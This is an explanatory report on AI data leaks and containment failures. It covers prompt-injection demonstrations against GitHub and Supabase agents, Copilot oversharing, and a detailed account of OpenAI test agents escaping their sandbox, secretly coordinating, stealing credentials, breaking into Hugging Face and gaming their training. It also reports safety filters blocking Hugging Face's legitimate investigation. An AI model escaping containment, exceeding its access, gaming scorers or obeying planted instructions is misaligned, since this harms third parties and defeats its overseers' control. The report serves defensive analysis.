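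Microsoft gives the example of an employee who asks Copilot about their company's structure and gets confidential details of a coming reorganisation. It is hard to know how often this happens. Bargury says Zenity has seen many cases of agents giving employees important information they shouldn't have had, but gives no figures, and Zenity sells protection against the problem.

*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Many others went ahead, and Redmond puts the number of paid licences at over 30 million, just under 7% of Microsoft 365's installed base.

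Microsoft could fairly reply that the employee could have opened the same file without Copilot. Willison (2024) likewise describes the problem as one of AI systems "working exactly as advertised". The faulty permissions meet the test for a root cause, because correct ones would have prevented the harm. The company still has to consider the tool, because permission mistakes that rarely mattered before it was installed can now lead anyone who asks an ordinary question to a file they shouldn't see.

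Correcting years of permissions takes time, so Microsoft offers some quicker controls. An administrator can temporarily limit Copilot's search to chosen sites, run reports that identify overshared ones, or hide particular sites from both Copilot and company-wide search. Hiding a site makes its files harder to find again but doesn't change who may open them, so an employee with a link to the salary file can still read it.

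### Confidential labels that Copilot ignored

Companies can also keep a document away from Copilot while still letting employees open it. They label the document confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that bars Copilot from processing anything with that label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but couldn't disclose the email's contents.

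In early 2026 a coding error made Copilot Chat ignore this policy in the Sent Items and Drafts email folders and summarise confidential messages from them. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The fault lasted about three weeks at least, and possibly much longer, because it was unclear whether the error came from a recent change or had always been there. According to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*, Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

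ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's assurance that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since users had written the messages themselves. But the policy is meant to keep text out of Copilot even when the user is allowed to read it. Once a confidential email is in the model's context, the model may repeat it in a draft meant for somebody else, or an injected instruction like the one in EchoLeak may cause it to be sent out.

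Microsoft 365 for IT Pros adds that confidential emails routinely end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder before release seems easy. The policy also had gaps by design, and only began to cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in every storage location in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

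### Connectors with broad credentials

A connector's credential determines what the model can read in the connected service. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the risk with GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub keeps software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, on a public one.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones, and posted an issue containing an instruction for the model. The account's owner asked Claude to look at the public repository's issues. Claude followed the instruction, read the private repositories and copied what it found into a proposed code change on the public one, where anybody could see it. The leak included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP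 server* explains that Claude could reach the private data because the server worked through the user's account.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped this. However, Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "always allow" instead. A token limited to the one public repository the task concerned would have been more dependable, because the model would have had no private data to copy.

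Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server, because the server's code is not at fault. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a partial remedy, free scanning of tool calls that involve public repositories, to catch secrets such as access tokens before they leak. The scanning would probably miss most of what leaked in the demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move house, because this information doesn't look like an access token.

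Willison (2025) describes a similar demonstration, in which researchers at General Analysis used an MCP server for Supabase, a company that provides databases for apps. Many of these databases use row-level security, rules that determine which rows each account can read. With these rules, a customer can see only their own support tickets. But the MCP server connected with the service_role key, which bypasses the rules. When a developer asked Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets, an instruction in a customer's message led the agent to copy private data into a ticket that the customer could read.

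Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that no customer has reported a leak through MCP, and that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which remains fully enforced. It also acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The two sources seem to agree that the rules still applied to ordinary accounts but not to the server's key. A customer's data could therefore end up in a stranger's support ticket, whether or not this is called a bypass.

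Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company now recommends connecting agents only to a development database or an anonymised copy, never directly to production data. It admits that many people who build apps by instructing an AI have only a production database.

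Developers can also set the server to read-only mode and limit it to a single project. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket in the demonstration, but Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. The agent can read as much as before, and it may have another tool that can send the data out.

### Customers who could see each other's data

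Asana makes software for organising projects and teams. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server that let customers query their Asana data from AI tools. According to UpGuard (2025), a bug that was apparently present from the start could let users of the server see other organisations' data. Asana found the bug on 4 June, so the exposure lasted almost five weeks.

Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. The data it could expose included task and project details, comments and uploaded files. Asana said this exposure was limited by the permissions of the person using the server. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data.

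Asana took the server offline, corrected the code, and told customers on 16 June. Lyons reports in The Register that the shutdown lasted from 5 to 17 June. Customers then had to reconnect manually, so each could decide whether to use the server again. Asana also asked them to delete any data they had received that wasn't theirs. That may have been difficult, since an AI tool could already have summarised the data or copied it into another document.

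In this exposure, even a cautious user asking an honest question could receive another company's data, without any mistake by the model. Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report, so it isn't clear which control failed, but a server that many companies share needs to check that the data in each reply belongs to the organisation that asked. When a company adds a new route to existing data, it has to enforce the separation between organisations again.

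### Databases open to anyone

Outsiders can get an AI tool's data without using the tool if they can connect directly to its database. Researchers found databases open in this way at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025, and at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in early 2026. Kim and colleagues cite servers that exposed users' chats and credentials as one example of how serious agents' security problems have become. Stolen credentials are particularly harmful because a stranger can use them to get into other services.

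Companies outside AI make the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had leaked details of an unreleased model and an exclusive event through an unsecured data store, and compared this with accidental exposures at Apple, Google and several games companies. The basic fix is to require a login and accept connections only from the company's own servers. The company should also replace any credentials the database contained, since closing the database doesn't erase copies people have already made.

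### When excess access becomes a leak

An AI assistant with excess access may run for years without leaking anything, whereas an open database exposes all its contents at once. In June 2025 Willison wrote that an attacker can steal data through an AI tool that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. He calls these three conditions the "lethal trifecta", and both connector demonstrations met all of them.

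| Condition | GitHub demonstration | Supabase demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The user's private repositories | Database rows that the customer had no right to read |
| Untrusted content | A stranger's issue | A customer's support message |
| A way to send data out | A proposed code change that anyone could read | A support ticket that the customer could read |

If the GitHub agent could not read any private data, for example because its token gave access only to the public repository, the model might still follow the stranger's instruction and publish something, but everything it could publish would already be public.

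If the agent read no untrusted content, an attacker could not give it instructions. A developer might do this by showing the agent only issues written by the project's own staff. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a comparable option for Copilot's administrators, a setting that stops Copilot from drawing on external emails. The setting was still in preview in August 2026 and is off by default, perhaps because many employees want help with those emails.

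If the agent had no way to send data out, it could still collect private data, but only its user would see the result. The ability to send data out is the hardest condition to remove with confidence, because almost any contact with another computer can carry information. When researchers found EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send emails, but it could still leak data through an image address.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests similar changes for an email agent, which could read only messages from trusted senders, access less of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. It adds that these limits may make the agent less useful.

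The bookkeeper's AI assistant has to read suppliers' emails and reply to them, so her firm can't remove the untrusted content or the assistant's ability to send data out. The firm can limit the private data the assistant sees to the thread it is answering. The supplier has normally seen everything in that thread, so a reply that repeats it reveals nothing new. Whether data counts as private depends on who would receive it. The rule David C passes on about lowering a model's privileges has the same effect.

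A developer can also keep the conditions in separate sessions. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session, so it can work on private code in one session and read strangers' issues in another. This works only if nothing carries over between sessions. If the agent keeps notes, for example, a stranger's instruction could reach a later session with access to private code. Some newer designs instead track where each piece of data came from, so that an agent can handle both private code and strangers' issues in a single session.

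Supabase restates the conditions "in technical terms" as a model that interprets ordinary language, tools the model can call by itself, and access to private data. This version leaves out untrusted content, so an agent that reads only records written by company staff meets the conditions as fully as one that reads strangers' messages, even though the second is much easier to attack. Willison's version is more useful to a developer deciding what to remove.

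### Harm that the three conditions miss

Willison's conditions describe how someone can steal data by planting an instruction, so they don't cover destructive actions. The agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted databases without an outsider's instruction and without sending data to anyone. An agent with no access to private data can still delete files, spend money or, like the bookkeeper's assistant, accept a price rise.

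Data can also leak when one or more of the three conditions is absent. An employee can learn about a reorganisation just by asking Copilot a question, without anyone planting an instruction. The bookkeeper's assistant might send an invoice to the wrong customer by mistake. Asana's server could reveal another company's files in response to an honest request, and a stranger who finds an open database can read it without using a model. A developer who checked only for the three conditions could miss all of these leaks.

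Even when a tool meets all three conditions, a leak happens only if the model follows the planted instruction and any approval step fails. But no one can yet guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, so such a tool needs some other reliable control on what it can send.

### Why access is hard to narrow

An employee whose task needs 12 documents may not know which ones she needs or where they are, which may be why she asked an assistant. Something therefore has to search all 200,000 documents to find them. A separate search program could do this and pass only the best matches to the model, which would limit how much enters the context at once. But the model usually writes the search request, so an injected instruction could make it search for something else.

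Administrators also don't know in advance what people will ask for. If the employee gives the assistant 50 tasks in a month, and each needs a different 12 documents, the tasks need 600 documents in total. Even if an administrator foresaw every task and gave the assistant permanent access to exactly those 600, it would have access to 588 documents it didn't need for any given task.

To remove that excess, the system would have to grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this adaptive least privilege and lists it as an open research question. This approach works poorly for recurring jobs, such as a daily calendar update based on the contents of an inbox. The user would have to grant the same access every day, and would probably soon look for a way to make the access permanent.

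Permissions are often too coarse to limit an AI tool to the data its task requires. Some of Copilot's controls apply to whole sites, and a site may contain both the holiday policy and the salary file. Invariant Labs argues that conventional token permissions are too rigid for agents, although it sells a product that applies finer rules. In September 2025 Supabase was still planning tokens that would limit an agent to particular tools and data. Developers who have to grant either too much access or none will usually grant too much, because the product doesn't work without access.

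Kim and colleagues treat data access as a design choice that ranges from no sensitive data, through specified sensitive data, to any sensitive data. Wider access lets an agent handle more complex tasks, but it also makes the possible breach worse. An assistant limited to the purchasing site can compare the 12 contracts, but it can't warn the employee that the legal department has already rejected one of them. She would notice that gap quickly and might ask for wider access, whereas excess access causes her no trouble until something leaks.

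The early reductions are probably the easiest. Limiting the assistant to the purchasing site removed over 99.8% of the excess, and the administrator only had to know which department the employee was working with. To remove the other 288 documents, the administrator would have to know what the employee was going to ask.

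## How did the three causes combine in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in a research environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, so the incident is poor evidence of how secure ChatGPT or Codex was at the time.

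The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is still the best-documented case in which weak containment, missing guardrails and overexposed data all contributed to the same harm. Both companies published accounts, and outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to publish anything. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that laws in California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

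The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed. Each agent should have worked alone, without internet access.

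### From the first note to the public reports

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service; around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some of the internet access |
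| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service; a security tool raises an alert, but the test continues |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity makes the service unavailable; staff discover the intrusion and rebuild the service |
| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents soon reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
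| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity; it finds the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and discloses it the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

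The outside researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the servers that process users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

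### A package service connected to both sides

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents often needed to install software. OpenAI therefore let them use JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which it hosted itself. The sandboxes could contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could contact the internet, so an agent that found a flaw in the service could make it send requests elsewhere. Copilot's image policy and Vercel's firewall had a similar weakness.

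The service also undermined the isolation between agents. Wijk and colleagues explain that it did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent allowed to install packages could also leave messages for the others. One agent's discovery could then help hundreds more.

Some of the other barriers worked. On 9 July an agent gained root access to the virtual machine that ran its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls stopped the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI had rebuilt that service only days earlier and blocked the flaws it knew about, but the service still connected the sandboxes to the internet, and the agents found other flaws in it.

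Hugging Face had containment problems too. Its servers process datasets that anyone can upload, and a malicious dataset could make them run code. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

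### Safeguards switched off and warnings missed

OpenAI normally uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with dangerous cyberattacks. It turned them off for ExploitGym because the test can't measure how well a model attacks software if the model refuses to try. This was reasonable for that purpose, but it made the remaining controls more important.

Monitoring would not have spoiled the measurement in the same way. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had studied the incident by then and knew what to look for.

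People also had chances to intervene. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the messages or did not grasp their importance, even though the June responders and another team had seen them. The company had no rule requiring staff to stop a run after such findings.

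Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because guardrails blocked legitimate work. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym if it ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. This setup could reduce the tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer for Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the rates behind the reduction.

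A 100-fold reduction would be valuable, but it might not have been enough here. It would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that others then used. The attack might have stalled with fewer agents to share the work, but relying on that would be risky.

### One shared credential and many exposed ones

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credential for the package service. This gave agents on unrelated tasks access to a shared store and made it harder to tell which agent had done what. In June, agents used the credential and a flaw in the service to gain administrator access.

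The shared credential was a weakness, but it was probably not a root cause of the July attack. OpenAI removed it from new work on 5 and 6 July, but two days later agents were exchanging messages again because the rebuilt service let them write to it without logging in. Even in June, the flaw might have been just as exploitable if each sandbox had had its own credential.

The credentials that agents found on the internet mattered more. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, all of which allowed file uploads. Their owners had exposed them, so anyone who found them could have used them. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) says that agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

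Once inside Hugging Face, the agents collected more credentials from the workers, including some for databases, code repositories, cloud services and the company's messaging system. The workers open files from strangers, so it was unsafe to keep credentials there. OpenAI's own research network had a similar problem. On 19 July, agents there read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the store where OpenAI kept them. This intrusion was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but other actions in it had triggered an alert earlier that day that led OpenAI to discover its role in the attack.

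### Was the environment ever sealed?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a package service. Khlaaf has audited systems used in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet, and thinks technology companies have a very different idea of safety.

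This explanation passes the test for a root cause. If the sandboxes had been unable to contact the package service, the agents could not have exploited its flaws or used it to exchange messages. OpenAI could probably have installed the necessary packages before each test, although this would have been less convenient. It later removed the service from the research environment, which suggests that the connection was not essential.

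OpenAI's first account emphasised that the environment was "highly isolated" and that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in the package service. This account is partly right, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the vendor did not know about the flaw. More capable models can find flaws that earlier models and human testers missed.

But fixing that one flaw would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents had found one set of flaws by June, and they found more within days of OpenAI's repairs. Nobody can guarantee that a large piece of software has no flaws left, so the missing control must be one that works even when the software is faulty. Unknown flaws also don't explain why the test continued after the June alert. The models' ability counts as part of the trigger, for the same reason that their susceptibility to prompt injection does.

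By August, OpenAI had moved closer to Khlaaf's view. It conceded in its technical report that having no direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach and exploit shared services.

### Did training teach the models to cheat?

The August reports add an explanation based on how OpenAI trained the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by getting round the intended task. One was supposed to recreate a program but instead gained access to the original and copied it. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to their behaviour in July.

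The test gave the agents reason to look for shortcuts. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join in.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they assumed it would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. OpenAI first reported that they had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of making contact with one another.

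The training explanation partly passes the root-cause test. OpenAI can correct a scoring system that rewards cheating, and it can teach models to stop when a task is impossible. If it had done both, far fewer agents would probably have looked for a way out. But the evidence linking training to the attack is a pattern in past runs, not an experiment that changed the training and measured the result. OpenAI also could not have been sure that every agent would behave, even with better training. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others had the same doubts and carried on.

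Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This is a good reason to improve training as well, but not a strong reason to rely on it, because containment can limit an agent whether it is cheating, mistaken or following a stranger's instruction.

The explanations are compatible because the failures came one after another. In the version of the bookkeeper's story with two open routes, restoring one control left the other route open. But in this incident, the agents had to look for a shortcut, escape the sandbox, avoid being stopped, find credentials and get Hugging Face's servers to run their code. A reliable control at any of these steps could have prevented or limited the break-in. Sealing the sandbox is the strongest candidate because it would have worked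 earliest, before anyone outside OpenAI was at risk.

OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been unusual, but an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening for a while. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has since acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet.

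### What the outside researchers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They had the main collection of messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that these covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

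OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

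The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The researchers took some time to notice mistakes the agents had made, and they expect that others remain.

The outside report is therefore good evidence of how the agents cooperated and what reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence about the three causes. The accounts of the package service, the missing monitors and the shared credential come mostly from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings. OpenAI has an interest in how people understand the incident, but many of the details it published are unflattering, including the alert in June. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents.

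### OpenAI's changes and a second pause

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security measures in August. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network limits at the sandbox and around the wider group of servers. It also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity. A rule like that would probably have stopped the run in June.

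On 20 September an agent escaped again. It was doing a search task in training and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot through domain name (DNS) lookups. This type of gap was already known from Amazon's sandbox for agents. Kahn describes this as the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, far sooner than in July. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours. In June, by contrast, the staff had decided not to stop the test.

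OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had argued that the training was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

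OpenAI has since moved this work into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. Those models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October.

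## How are these flaws classified, and how common is each cause?

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is only one case, so it can't show how often containment fails compared with guardrails or limits on data. Measuring that requires sorting many flaws into categories and counting them, and several groups have published categories that could be used. Some are based on the coding mistake, others on the type of risk or the part of an agent where an attack begins. None are consistently based on the missing control, so anyone counting the three causes has to match them to the published categories first.

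### What each scheme sorts by

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the CWE catalogue, which sorts flaws by the mistake in a program's code or design. CWE-78, for example, covers programs that put outside text into an operating system command without making it safe first. The MCP server that looked up network ports had this flaw, and a badly written web form could have it too. Advisories usually list one or more CWE numbers, so it is easy to count how often each appears.

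MITRE has added some entries for generative AI to its CWE list. CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly validate a model's output, which is close to a missing output guardrail. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts in which the model can't tell outside text from the developer's instructions. Developers can add the missing validation, but CWE-1427 overlaps with prompt injection, which nobody can yet fully prevent.

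The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks in much broader categories. These mix triggers (prompt injection), types of harm (sensitive information disclosure) and missing limits (excessive agency), and a single incident can easily involve all three.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a separate list numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The examples that Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose for it show how much classification depends on who does it. They file EchoLeak under "agent goal hijack", which describes the trigger rather than the missing control. They file the GitHub MCP demonstration under supply chain vulnerabilities, although the list's "identity and privilege abuse" category seems a better fit for a token with too much access.

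*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) classifies vulnerabilities by where in the agent they arise. It divides an agent into four layers. The perception layer takes in text and other input, the brain layer reasons and plans, the action layer calls tools and runs code, and the interaction layer handles exchanges with other agents, shared memory and outside services. If instructions injected into an email lead an agent to delete files, the vulnerability belongs to the perception layer, even if a check in the action layer would have stopped the deletion.

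These schemes weren't designed around the three causes, so the matches in the table are approximate. The table separates output guardrails from action guardrails because most of the schemes treat them differently.

| Cause | CWE | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | Hossain and colleagues' layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor containment | Improper isolation (CWE-653); execution with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) | No category of its own; partly excessive agency | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Action: code injection, sandbox escape |
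| Missing output guardrail | Improper validation of generative AI output (CWE-1426); code injection (CWE-94); cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Action: code injection |
| Missing action guardrail | Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | Excessive agency | Tool misuse (ASI02) | Action: tool manipulation |
| Overexposed data | Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200); missing authentication (CWE-306) | Sensitive information disclosure; partly excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | None |

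The gaps in the table affect counts of each cause. OWASP's LLM list has no category for a missing or faulty sandbox, so a count based on it can't include sandbox flaws. The four layers have no category for excess access, probably because Hossain and colleagues classify attacks, and an employee who receives the salary file after asking Copilot an ordinary question isn't attacking anything.

### 295 advisories from GitHub

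Shifat and colleagues, who found no new class of coding weakness in AI software, also produced one of the few counts that use both CWE and the OWASP list. They searched GitHub's public database for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" or "mcp", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 software packages.

A keyword search can return flaws in packages that merely mention AI tools, and GitHub's records have no field to separate these from flaws in the tools themselves, so the researchers read each package's documentation. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 of the advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general software that AI tools often use, such as databases. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models.

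About two-thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical in severity. Developers had fixed about four-fifths of the flaws by the time the researchers collected the data, but they had fixed only 12 of the 22 flaws in packages written in the Go programming language.

The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 advisories. Unsafe deserialisation (loading saved data in a way that can run code hidden in it) had 22. CWE has two entries for command injection, one with 22 advisories and the other, CWE-78, with 19. Together these four entries appear 87 times, although some advisories may list more than one of them.

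All four weaknesses can let an attacker run code or commands, so a good sandbox would have limited the harm in many of these cases. But an advisory for a software package can't show how often a sandbox was missing, because each developer who installs the package decides whether to run it in one.

Shifat and colleagues studied the types of risk in a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories that were clearly or possibly about AI software. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory one or more categories from the 2025 OWASP list, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.76, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

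Supply chain was the largest category, with 44 advisories. Excessive agency had 20, prompt injection 18, and sensitive information disclosure 17. Unbounded consumption, in which someone can use up a system's resources or its owner's money, also had 17. Improper output handling had 12, data and model poisoning had 7, and weaknesses in the databases that AI tools search for relevant text had 1. No advisories fell under misinformation or the leaking of a developer's standing instructions.

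The order of the middle group is not very reliable. In a sample of this size, chance alone could move a figure of 20 by about six either way, so excessive agency may be no more common than sensitive information disclosure.

The supply chain figure needs even more care. GitHub's database covers packages that developers install to build other products, so almost any flaw in it is a supply chain risk to somebody. The label also describes only how a flaw reaches a product, and the missing control could be almost anything. Among the 44 advisories, the researchers found nine cases of operating system command injection, six of missing authentication, and five each of code injection, other command injection and unsafe deserialisation.

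### Why the counts can't be added together

Thirty-seven of the 100 advisories have more than one label, so adding the counts for different labels can count some advisories twice. For example, 20 advisories are labeled excessive agency and 12 are labeled improper output handling, both of which involve a missing guardrail. Eight advisories have both labels, so the total for missing guardrails is 24, not 32.

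Including prompt injection makes the double counting worse. The three labels appear 50 times in all. Ten advisories combine prompt injection with excessive agency, ten combine it with improper output handling, and eight combine excessive agency with improper output handling. Seven advisories have all three labels and are counted in each of these groups. The number of separate advisories is therefore 50 − (10 + 10 + 8) + 7, or 29.

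To illustrate the full combination, Shifat and colleagues use several advisories, including one for the MCP server that looked up network ports. A chart of the labels would show this flaw as three problems, although the developer could fix it by changing how the server builds one command.

Half of the 20 excessive-agency cases also involve prompt injection, so the two causes' shares of flaws, 20% and 18%, overlap and should not be treated as rival explanations. In the ten cases with both labels, the injected text triggers the harm and the tool's excess authority makes it possible. The other ten could cause harm without an injected prompt, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not fix them.

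The overlap is greater for improper output handling, where 10 of the 12 cases also involve prompt injection. This makes sense because unchecked output is most useful to an attacker who can influence what the model writes. Unchecked output can also cause problems without an attacker, such as when an AI tutor's sample script accidentally runs in a student's browser, but people are unlikely to publish an advisory unless they can describe an attack.

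### What incident data changed in OWASP's 2026 list

Shifat and colleagues used the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. The current edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August 2026, draws on thousands of real-world security incidents. Invicti, which sells security testing, puts the number at 7,714 in its blog post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The post says that OWASP had never before analysed a set of incidents for the list, and that the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote.

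According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them. It also renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" so that the category covers any text in the model's context that users aren't supposed to see. The table shows the old ranks, the new order from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the counts from the 100 advisories.

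| Category | Rank in 2025 edition | Rank in 2026 edition | Advisories out of 100 (Shifat and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
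| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The ranking does not measure frequency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, even though relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Invicti's headline says the top risk "almost didn't make it".

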